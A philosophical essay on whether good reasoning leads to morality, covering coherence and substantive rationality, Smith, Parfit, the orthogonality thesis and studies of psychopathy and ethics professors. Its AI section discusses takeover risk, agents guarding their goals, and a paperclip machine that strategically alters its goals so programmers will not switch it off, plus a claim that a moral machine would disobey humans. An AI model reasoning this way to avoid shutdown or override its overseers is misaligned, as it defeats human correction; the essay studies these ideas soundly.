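People who ask why they should be moral can also ask why they should be coherent, though they sometimes expect the charge of incoherence to end the discussion. Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no general reason to be coherent. As a review of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* puts his point, there seems to be no good answer to why we should always comply with rules of coherence. If a hesitant killer intends a murder but won't buy the poison she needs, it is hard to see what would be good about her attitudes fitting together, apart from the good of giving up the murder.

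Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like something we must correct. He answers that the pressure comes from the reasons people think they have. The reluctant poisoner believes she has decisive reason to stop, so it seems to her that she must, but she has no additional reason to make her attitudes match. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* argues that this account fails. The account seems to have trouble with Wallace's example of a woman who plans to meet her lover although she thinks the affair is a mistake. She doesn't believe she has good reason to go, yet she would seem to be making an error if she refused to catch the only train there.

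John Broome thinks rationality is coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational, even if one of them has salmonella in her fish and so has a reason not to eat it. He concludes that rationality can't consist in responding to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it concerns only the reasons a person's evidence makes available, and these may be the same for both diners. Broome once disagreed with Kolodny about whether we have reason to be coherent, but *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* says he has since come close to agreeing. The paper itself defends the opposite of Kolodny's view, at least for people who think reasons are basic and can't be derived from facts about rationality.

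The best argument against Kolodny may be that people take the charge of irrationality seriously, and it is unclear why they should if they have no reason to be coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in *Notes to Structural Rationality*, say that coherence would matter enough if there were always some reason to respond as it requires. One possible reason is that people who keep intentions they won't carry out tend to waste time and money. This gives someone planning a holiday a sensible reason to be coherent. The hesitant killer may also waste money on preparations, but that is hardly a reason for her to buy the poison.

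### Is one kind of rationality more basic?

Kiesewetter thinks coherence is a by-product of responding correctly to reasons. On his view, attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them must lack support, whatever the person's situation. For example, no evidence could support both believing that a powder is lethal and believing that it is harmless. Someone who always responded correctly to her reasons would therefore never hold both beliefs. Fink describes this view as making structural irrationality a subdomain of substantive irrationality.

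Critics point to cases where reasons allow more than one attitude. Suppose someone's evidence permits her to be 60 or 61 per cent confident of rain, and so 40 or 39 per cent confident of dry weather. If she is 61 per cent confident of rain and 40 per cent confident of dry weather, her evidence permits each attitude, but together they add up to 101 per cent. Kiesewetter's supporters can deny that evidence ever permits two levels of confidence in the same claim.

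Kiesewetter also calls people irrational only when their attitudes guarantee a failure of this kind. On this view, most wrongdoers respond badly to their reasons without being irrational. Worsnip thinks this gives strange results. Suppose that morality always required us to produce the most happiness and overrode everything else. Intending to start a nuclear war would not be irrational, because a war could do more good than harm in some situation, but choosing a relative's slightly smaller happiness over a stranger's slightly greater happiness would be irrational, because no situation could justify it.

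Other philosophers try to derive reasons from coherence, so that what a person has reason to do is what she would want if she were fully coherent. Wallace and Kiesewetter suspect that this leads to surprising conclusions unless the theorist builds assumptions about reasons into the idea of a coherent person. Without those assumptions, a fully coherent Caligula would seem to have reason to make people suffer.

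Worsnip thinks neither of the two kinds of rationality reduces to the other, and he and Fogal also defend the distinction in *Which Reasons?*. The encyclopedia's example is a baseball fan who overrates her evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief lacks support, but as long as she doesn't realise this, it doesn't conflict with anything else she thinks. Treating coherence as a separate kind of rationality makes it harder to explain why coherence matters. But both Worsnip and Kiesewetter allow that a poisoner could be coherent while ignoring excellent reasons to stop.

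### How much of the dispute is verbal?

We can test this by describing the untroubled poisoner without using the word "rational". She is coherent and well informed, and she doesn't care whether her brother-in-law lives. Does she have a reason to spare him?

Broome and Worsnip need not disagree about the answer. Broome accepts that people's reasons can support one act over another, but doesn't call responding to those reasons rationality. The two could settle much of their disagreement by saying "structural" or "substantive" each time. A Humean could use the same terms and still say that the poisoner has no reason to stop. To settle whether that is true, philosophers need an argument about whether reasons depend on what a person cares about. A dictionary or a survey of how people use "irrational" would not be enough.

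Hurka's disagreement with substantive theorists is only partly verbal. He can accept that the fraudster has reason to leave the 2,000 households alone, and call the man's indifference to that reason a vice. But Hurka also thinks that developing one's rationality is good in itself, so what counts as rationality matters to his theory. If people recognise the worth of others through the same capacity they use to weigh evidence and make plans, the hospital founder has developed that capacity further than the fraudster has. To find out, we would need to know how people come to recognise that worth and whether reasoning alone could be enough.

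## Whether better reasoning would change an agent's final ends

Would the untroubled poisoner still want her brother-in-law dead if she learned every relevant fact, imagined each outcome vividly and removed every inconsistency from her attitudes? If everyone who reasoned this well ended up wanting the same things, and those things were decent, rationality would lead to virtue even on a purely formal account.

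### Smith's convergence claim

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that fully rational people would want the same things. He held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. He took much of his account of deliberation from Williams, but thought Williams had neglected an important part of it, in which people try to justify their desires by finding more general ones that explain and support them. A man who wants fair treatment for his daughter at school and fair pay for his staff may come to want fairness for people in general. The new desire makes his desires more unified, and Smith thought this gave him a reason to acquire it, even though it is a final end.

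People who start with different desires might still end up with different coherent sets of desires. Smith denied this, partly because of what we mean by "reason". Two people who argue about whether there is reason to keep a promise seem to be disagreeing about a single question, rather than each reporting what follows from their own desires. So when we talk about reasons, we assume that fully rational people would agree. Smith also found some encouragement in the history of moral argument, in which people who once disagreed deeply about slavery came to agree. But he accepted that the assumption might be false, in which case nobody would have reasons of this kind. The argument from meaning therefore shows only what has to be true if there are such reasons.

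Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who aims at other people's suffering, is a difficult case for Smith. Trying to unify Caligula's desires wouldn't make him kinder, because he already has one general desire that explains all the rest. His desires are as unified as those of a saint who wants everyone to be happy, and more unified than those of most people, who care about their families, a football team and, occasionally, strangers.

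A defender of Smith might point out that Caligula makes an exception for himself, since he presumably doesn't want to suffer. But Caligula could remove the exception by wanting to suffer too, or say that it is no odder than a mother's special concern for her own child. If the defender replies that a fully rational person would see other people's pain as a reason to stop, she is no longer relying on coherence.

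### Indifference to future Tuesdays

People may call Caligula irrational simply because his wickedness appalls them. Parfit's example avoids this problem, because his man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is odd but harmless. The man cares equally about the rest of his future, but he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day, even though he knows that agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, a person can be well informed and skilled at planning and still have an irrational final preference.

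The man may not be coherent over time, though. Parfit said that the man minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he might pay £10 to exchange a headache on Wednesday for an agonising operation on Tuesday. Just after midnight he would pay £100 to change back, which would leave him £110 poorer and still facing the headache. A formal theorist can criticise him for this without deciding whether pain on Tuesdays matters.

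Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* describes Indy, a version of the man whose preferences never change. Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. He doesn't mind the pain when it comes, so it makes sense that he doesn't mind it in advance. When we picture him in this much detail, he no longer seems clearly irrational. Richard Chappell sets out Street's argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

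Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels, not on the day. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would produce the suffering, and on Tuesday it would first make him believe that it was Wednesday, so that he felt the pain fully instead of becoming detached. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible but does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent but still seems irrational.

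This objection works against using Indy to defend Parfit's man. Street could still say that our intuitions about such a strange person are unreliable, since nobody has met one. A follower of Smith could say that the man's exception for Tuesdays makes his desires less unified, so better reasoning would remove it. That explanation seems right for Parfit's man, but it does not apply to Caligula, whose cruelty has no such exception.

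### The orthogonality thesis

The question matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because engineers might build capable reasoners with nothing like a human upbringing or biology. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't fix its position along the other. A very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

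Bostrom says "almost any" because a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something richer. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if his indifference is irrational. The orthogonality thesis is therefore weaker than the Humean view that no final end is irrational in itself, and a substantive theorist can accept it. She would say that the paperclip machine was clever but not fully rational, as Aristotle would say of the poisoner.

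*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the orthogonality thesis with Hume's claim that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. Bostrom agrees that Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. If beliefs can't move anyone without a desire, nothing a machine learns will by itself give it a new goal. But he thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing we could call beliefs and desires.

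The orthogonality thesis has several readings. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function represents numerically what an agent cares about.) A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, adds a reading about likelihood.

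- Weak form: for almost any level of intelligence and almost any goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both.
- Strong form: an agent could have both in any environment.
- Likelihood: a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another.

If even one paperclip maximiser is possible, intelligence does not guarantee good ends. Intelligent agents could still tend to have good ends, which is compatible with both the weak and strong forms of orthogonality. The Forum post criticises Stuart Armstrong, a defender of orthogonality, for arguing only against the extreme opposite view, that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals.

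### From moral truth to better goals

A superintelligence, as writers on this subject use the word, would greatly outperform people in almost every kind of thinking, including thinking about ethics. Some philosophers have therefore suggested that it would discover what is right and then do it. The argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A capable enough reasoner would find them.
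3. Knowing them would motivate it to act on them.
4. That motive would prevail over the goals it already had.

Each premise depends on a different view in ethics.

| Premise | View it needs | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | Moral realism | People who think that moral judgements only express attitudes, or that all of them are mistaken |
| A capable reasoner would find them | Reasoning and evidence can give anyone moral knowledge | Moral sceptics, and Aristotelians who think that only good people can see what is best |
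| Knowing them would motivate it | Motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it | Externalists, who think that a person can make the judgement and be unmoved |
| The motive would prevail | Moral motives outweigh all others, at least in a capable reasoner | Anyone who thinks that a person can knowingly do wrong because she wants something else more |

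Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the required combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He groups premises three and four together as internalism. Separating them helps because most internalists claim only that moral judgements bring some motivation, which other motives can outweigh.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

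He also argues that internalism can't support the argument. Some amoralists can give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Even the strictest internalist accepts that someone could talk and argue in this way, but she says that such a person is not *sincerely judging* that an act is wrong, perhaps because he uses the word only to report what other people call wrong. She would say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, so her view doesn't rule out such a machine.

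The point shows that "knowing a moral truth" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means being able to identify wrong acts and explain why people condemn them, a brilliant reasoner could know moral truths and not care. If it also includes being moved by them, premise three is secure, but we have much less reason to accept premise two, because intelligence alone may not give a reasoner that kind of knowledge. A substantive theorist can answer that anyone who isn't moved has failed to understand something, as a person who has never seen colours doesn't fully understand what red is. A complete reasoner would then have the motive too. But the theorist would have to show that the unmoved person lacks understanding, and not simply a desire.

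Even if all four premises were true, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that pleasure might turn out to be the only thing of value. A moral machine might then replace human beings with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The fourth premise faces a further difficulty, because an agent usually has an instrumental reason not to let its final goals change. Häggström imagines a machine that has the goal of making paperclips and is considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and so far its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it switches, it will protect forests and make few paperclips, so switching is a mistake by its present standard.

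Bostrom lists protecting one's final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, among the aims useful to agents with very different final goals. On his account, such agents constantly revise their plans as they learn, but they do so to serve final goals that stay the same.

People can reason in this way too. Suppose someone offered the poisoner a pill that would make her love her brother-in-law. She would refuse it because she wants him dead, and if she took it, he would live. She might also avoid long conversations with his friends if she suspected that they would soften her. Dung suggests that a superintelligence might likewise be able to reflect on its final goals but have no motive to do so.

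This reasoning applies only to changes that an agent can foresee and choose. The poisoner might agree to dinner with the man, not expecting it to change her feelings, and come home unable to hate him. Her goal would have changed without her deciding that a change would serve it. If understanding a moral truth affects a reasoner directly, as the third premise implies, it might change her goals before she could prevent it.

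The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine intelligent enough to see that paperclips are worthless couldn't give up making them. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been, all along, to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. Like Finlay's claim that a man who sits singing in a burning hotel no longer intends to live, this reply has the weakness that no example could count against it. Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his opponents deny.

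People seem to change their final ends, often after reflection. Dung offers two replies. The first is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up by reflecting. This is hard to accept, because people starve themselves for political causes, and the love of music is not obviously a means to food. The second is that machines may acquire goals differently from people. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward, and a system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can use much the same method to train a system to win a video game or to collect points by going round in circles forever, which suggests that a system's skill and its goal come from separate sources.

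Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward at all to train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. He quotes Peter Railton's hypothesis that a system may need to learn sensitivity to what matters ethically to become fully sensitive to evidence, and vice versa. If so, clever machines that are indifferent to ethics would be possible but unlikely.

### Two meanings of intelligence

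The orthogonality thesis is one premise in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that no single understanding of intelligence makes both premises plausible.

Müller and Cannon examine the argument that AI threatens humanity. One premise is that a machine could escape human control, which they think would require general intelligence, the kind that people have but more of it. A program that plays chess better than any person isn't a threat, because it knows nothing about the world outside the board. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence is instrumental, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. A generally intelligent agent can also ask whether the goal is any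 good. They conclude that if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises, at least one premise is false, and that otherwise the argument is invalid.

They consider four replies: that an intelligent agent couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the revision. They answer that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life.

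Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it had. He is unsure how often it would reflect, and expects it to revise its final goals only in special circumstances, for the reason about paperclips given above. He sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, because he can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal.

The disagreement is clearest in the case of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Theorists of AI risk suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Häggström reports Müller and Cannon's complaint that these theorists never suppose it might realise that killing everyone is bad. He answers that the machine could certainly consider this idea, but that intelligence also means rejecting false ideas, such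 as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the idea that killing everyone is bad is false unless killing them reduces the number of wins.

Müller and Cannon presumably mean that killing everyone is bad whatever the machine wants. Häggström also considers this view, and answers that the machine might see that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments, or increases the world's suffering, and still care only about Go. That answer brings the argument back to the third and fourth premises.

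Häggström seems right that the argument about risk can use a single notion of intelligence. But although every ability can serve a goal, using the ability may change that goal. A spy who learns to see the world as her enemies do in order to deceive them may end up on their side. Müller and Cannon are therefore right to ask why reflection would leave a machine's final goals unchanged. The usual answer covers only the changes that a machine could choose to avoid.

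### Petersen on coherence among goals

Some philosophers think reflection could lead an agent to ethical goals even if there are no moral truths. Steve Petersen argues for this in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He starts from the difficulty of writing down in advance any goal as complicated as human well-being. If programmers can't specify such a goal completely, a superintelligence will have to learn it by reasoning about what its own final goals are, much as a person works out what she really wants from a career. Petersen thinks this reasoning is a search for coherence, in which the agent adjusts its general and particular aims until they fit together.

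An intelligent machine would also see that no sharp boundary separates its goals from those of others. Bostrom observes that advanced software might copy itself, exchange memories and redesign its personality, so it could make more sense to identify agents by their final values than by their bodies. A machine already has to make its present goals fit with those of its later versions. Petersen suggests that if these versions differ from other agents only in degree, the machine should make its goals fit with other agents' goals too. Taking everyone's goals into account in this way is close to thinking ethically.

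This argument improves on Smith's in one respect, since it gives the machine a reason to look beyond the desires it starts with. But it doesn't cover machines with simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, which have little to learn. It also resembles Smith's later comparison between a person's future self and other people, so Bukoski's objection applies again. A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side, as with night and day, and the poisoner's brother-in-law is clearly a different person from the poisoner. Also, an agent whose goals conflict with someone else's can restore harmony by getting rid of the other person. To rule that out, Petersen would have to say that the other person's goals count from the start, and Caligula would want a reason to accept that.

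### When an agent gains by changing its goals

An agent's present goals sometimes give it a reason to replace them, and Bostrom describes four kinds of case. An agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that other people will trust it. It might change its goals to please or frustrate those who care what they are. It might already want to become compassionate. Or it might delete part of a goal that takes up memory and will almost never matter.

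The first kind of case has the widest implications. Suppose a paperclip machine could make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if nobody stopped it, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its programmers will switch it off, so its expected output is 100 tonnes. If it visibly changed its goal to give equal weight to its programmers' wishes, they would leave it running and it would make 500 tonnes. By its present goal, it should make the change. If nobody could switch it off, it would keep its present goal, because changing would reduce its output from 1,000 tonnes to 500.

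Miller and colleagues tell a longer story like this. Their machine first learns to care about its programmers and then about humanity as a whole, because people it didn't care about would have reason to fear it. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. In this respect it does better than Gauthier's constrained maximiser, because it cares about people for their own sake, while the neighbour who owed a day's work on Tuesday had to act against his interests.

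Such cases show that an intelligent agent would not keep certain goals in some environments, which refutes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak form. Miller and colleagues think that an agent will usually change its goals in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change, just as the landowner had no reason to be fair to the villagers.

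The new goals aren't always kind, either. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that gives itself an intense aversion to giving in to blackmail, and quote a suggestion that an agent might adopt a desire for costly revenge so that others believe its threats. They argue that agents in a fiercely competitive world might converge on nearly the same goals, because agents with different goals wouldn't survive. Smith also expected convergence, but he thought people would reach it by justifying their desires.

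Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goals as moving through a space of possible goals. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but would all settle in the same place, wherever they started, if the argument from moral truth succeeds. There might instead be a modest number of places where goals can settle, with an agent's starting point determining which one it reaches.

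### Values from evolution

Two papers from 2026 give reasons to think that fewer final ends would be stable under better reasoning than Bostrom expects. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that we can't separate intelligence from values in the way the orthogonality thesis assumes. Animals evolved to notice and learn whatever helped them survive, so their perception involves valuing some things over others. For example, a bitter taste both feels unpleasant and predicts poison.

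Heylighen adds that no agent could manage without such values, because it would have too much to consider. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player who tried to examine every possible game would have to consider around 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent needs many overlapping values to judge what is relevant, so he thinks a machine obsessed with paperclips would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. The language models behind current chatbots avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. They absorb human values along with human knowledge, and in his view wouldn't suggest making paperclips out of people.

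The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what deserves its attention, but not that the values it uses to decide must be good or that it must have many final ends. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they beat every human player because they have learned which positions are promising and don't examine every possible game. The poisoner also has an excellent sense of relevance, since she considered the dose, the shop and the chances of arrest and ignored the weather.

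Heylighen also says that language models get their goals from their users, and need safeguards because a criminal might ask for help with a bomb or a blackmail note. If a model could help the criminal as well as it helps a teacher, its knowledge would be useful for either goal. He may still be right about likelihood, since a system trained on human writing is more likely to acquire human values than random ones. Experiments are needed to determine how robust those values are.

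Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers two ways an AI system might come to share our morality without being forced to. One is that, if moral realism is true, people and machines might discover the same moral truths, as they can prove the same theorem. She claims only a "decent chance" of this. She also insists that recognising an obligation doesn't make anyone fulfil it, since a free agent can do wrong. She therefore rejects the last step of the four-premise argument, even for a machine that knows exactly what is right. If such a machine did act on what it knew, it would disobey any human instructions that conflicted with morality.

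The other way is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they live in similar conditions, and Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings may develop similar norms because they need to cooperate. A group whose members kill each other freely won't last, so nearly all groups will have a rule against it. But that rule protects only members of the group. She recognises that a machine that no longer depended on people might delete its concern for them.

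Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies, and perhaps enjoy killing them. We would refuse it, even for a reward and even if we knew we would never suffer for taking it, because we care about babies now. A machine that had made concern for people part of its identity could refuse to delete that concern for the same reason. She thinks this would happen only if people also respected the machine's autonomy.

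Her example is persuasive, but the kind person and the poisoner both reason well from the ends they already have. The kind person turns down the Psychopathy Pill because she wants babies to be safe, and the poisoner turns down the pill that would make her love her brother-in-law because she wants him dead.

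## What studies of people and AI systems show

The untroubled poisoner, the coherent Caligula and the paperclip machine are imaginary. Studies of actual people and AI systems can test only some of the claims philosophers use these examples to discuss.

Suppose researchers found someone who reasoned impeccably and cared about nobody. Like the poisoner, she would refute the claim that rationality entails virtue only if she counted as rational, and no test of her memory, planning or intelligence could settle whether she did. Smith could also reply that no real person is an ideal agent. A study cannot show whether everyone has a reason to be moral, either.

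The claim that better reasoners usually become better people is easier to test. Researchers have to compare many people and measure how well they reason separately from how well they behave. They can seldom measure motives, so when they study conduct they will usually count Kant's merchant, who deals fairly out of self-interest, as an honest man.

### Psychopathy and practical reason

People with psychopathy are probably the nearest real counterparts to the poisoner. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 characteristics, each worth up to two points. A diagnosis requires a score of 30, and the average person scores about 4. Fewer than one person in a hundred has the disorder, and the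 vast majority are men. People with psychopathy typically do at least as well as others on intelligence tests, and many are skilled manipulators.

If psychopaths reason as well as everyone else and lack only certain feelings, their case supports the Humean view, because feeling would be what separates them from decent people. The philosopher Jesse Prinz calls psychopathy "the perfect test case" for his view that moral judgement requires emotion. He argues that people who feel little fear or sadness can't develop guilt or distress at other people's pain, and so never learn to make moral judgements.

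Rationalists think morality is part of practical rationality. If people with psychopathy reason badly, rationalists can say that this explains their bad conduct. In a case from the psychologist Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party wanted to buy beer but realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't feel like walking back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant. The case seems to support the rationalists, because this was a foolish way to get beer even for someone who cared nothing for the attendant.

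Heidi Maibom argues that such failures are typical of people with psychopathy. They are impulsive, overrate their own abilities and keep doing things that have stopped working. She thinks these problems make them worse at taking the means to their ends and at foreseeing the consequences of their actions. Jeanette Kennett describes them as rational only in the short term. Someone with the disorder might plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to be a doctor, without the training for either or any plan to get it.

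Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti read the evidence differently. They reviewed experiments in which people with psychopathy had to learn which actions brought rewards, and concluded that the participants probably missed certain kinds of information. On this reading, their means-end reasoning is intact. A person who doesn't notice that the rewards have changed will keep making the wrong choice, though he may still be able to take whatever means he knows about.

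The way clinicians define the disorder makes this evidence harder to use. The checklist includes impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals as well as callousness and delinquency. A callous person who plans carefully, such as a poisoner who studies toxicology and waits for the right moment, will therefore score lower than one who doesn't, and may never be diagnosed. When researchers find that people with the diagnosis plan badly, that result partly reflects the checklist's own criteria.

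The rationalist also has to answer Wonderly's question of why the moral problems of people with psychopathy seem so much worse than their general problems with reasoning. Plenty of people are impulsive, boast about their abilities and abandon one plan after another, but would be horrified to injure a stranger for beer money. If poor planning were enough to explain the robbery, we would expect many more of them to commit robberies.

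Kennett can reply that a rational agent must be able not only to find means to her ends, but also to step back from a desire, ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and control herself accordingly. She points out that children begin to do this at about the age when they start to tell moral rules from conventions. But many abilities appear at around that age, and they needn't depend on each other. Her reply also relies on a richer notion of rationality than the Humean accepts. Wonderly notes that someone who distinguishes coherence from responding to reasons may deny that the defects Kennett describes are irrational.

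The two explanations are also compatible. Maibom points out that if a lack of fear makes it harder to learn from punishment, it impairs a rational ability. Emotion would then matter to morality partly because it supports reasoning.

### Knowing that an act is wrong

Other experiments test whether people with psychopathy understand moral rules. Elliot Turiel devised a task in which people judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that children as young as three say they may talk in class if the teacher permits it, but may not hit someone even with the teacher's permission. In 1995 James Blair found that psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble with the task.

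Shaun Nichols uses this result against rationalists. He argues that if the patients failed because they reasoned badly, it is odd that young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities succeed. He thinks the patients lacked the normal emotional response to other people's suffering.

Blair's result is not secure enough to support the argument. His sample was small, and his participants made a surprising mistake. They tended to say that every transgression was wrong, whatever anyone in authority said, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of convention. Perhaps they couldn't tell moral rules from conventions. But a patient who wants his doctors to think well of him also has a reason to condemn everything, and recognizing that reason takes some skill in means-end reasoning. Later researchers found that people with psychopathy do fairly well on a modified version of the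 task, though critics reply that this version is easier.

Studies that use moral dilemmas disagree too. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several in which psychopathy made no difference to people's decisions, and several others in which it made them more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. Its own study found that people with strong psychopathic traits made different choices but did not differ in their moral judgements. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers a reason for the disagreement. Standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to a victim's distress, so they may miss a deficit in that response.

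*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which American participants read a set of dilemmas. Some judged whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others partly in their grasp of what society approves of and partly in their own standards.

If people can know that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, teaching them moral truths won't be enough to make them good. The clearest cases may be patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Adina Roskies reported that these patients went on making normal moral judgements but were no longer inclined to act on them. Motivational internalists can reply, as they do about imaginary amoralists, that the patients no longer make these judgements sincerely. To test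 that reply, researchers would need a way to identify sincere moral judgements without relying on whether they motivate the person, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

### The conduct of ethics professors

Ethics professors offer a different test, because they reason about morality for a living and most of them presumably have normal feelings. If such reasoning improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters: joining academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity and filling in questionnaires honestly. The researchers could also check some of the answers against direct evidence.

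Ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues, but they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. Opinion and conduct differed most on eating meat. About 60 per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Yet the three groups gave statistically similar answers when asked whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

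In related studies, ethicists were no less likely than comparable academics to steal library books, leave litter or behave rudely at conferences. They were also no less likely to have joined the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) argue in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that these results challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has substantial power over moral behaviour. When researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, the results were almost the same, except that ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

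The comparison can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. People who find it hard to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and studying it could have improved their behavior to the level of their colleagues'. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that philosophy may change people as undergraduates, leaving no further change to observe by the time they are professors. The other professors are also good reasoners, and many have presumably thought hard about how to live. The study therefore compares people by whether they reason about ethics professionally, not by how well they reason.

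An ethicist who condemns meat and eats it isn't a good example of someone rational but wicked either. If she believes that, all things considered, she ought not to order the steak, and she orders it anyway, she is incoherent in the same way as the reluctant poisoner. A formal theorist can therefore say that she needs to be more rational. But she may think only that eating meat is somewhat bad and that one dinner doesn't matter much, in which case her attitudes are coherent enough. The survey answers don't show which description fits most ethicists. Either way, years of skilled argument about morality seem to have had little effect on what they ate.

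### Teaching students about meat

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who studies what. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* reports one that Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran in 2017 with 1,332 students on four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Roughly half read a short article by James Rachels and discussed it for 50 minutes. Rachels argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering that factory farming causes. The others did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a related video. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who read Rachels to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

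The university's dining services and its supplier provided records of 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The fall seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the fall came from many students cutting down a little. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

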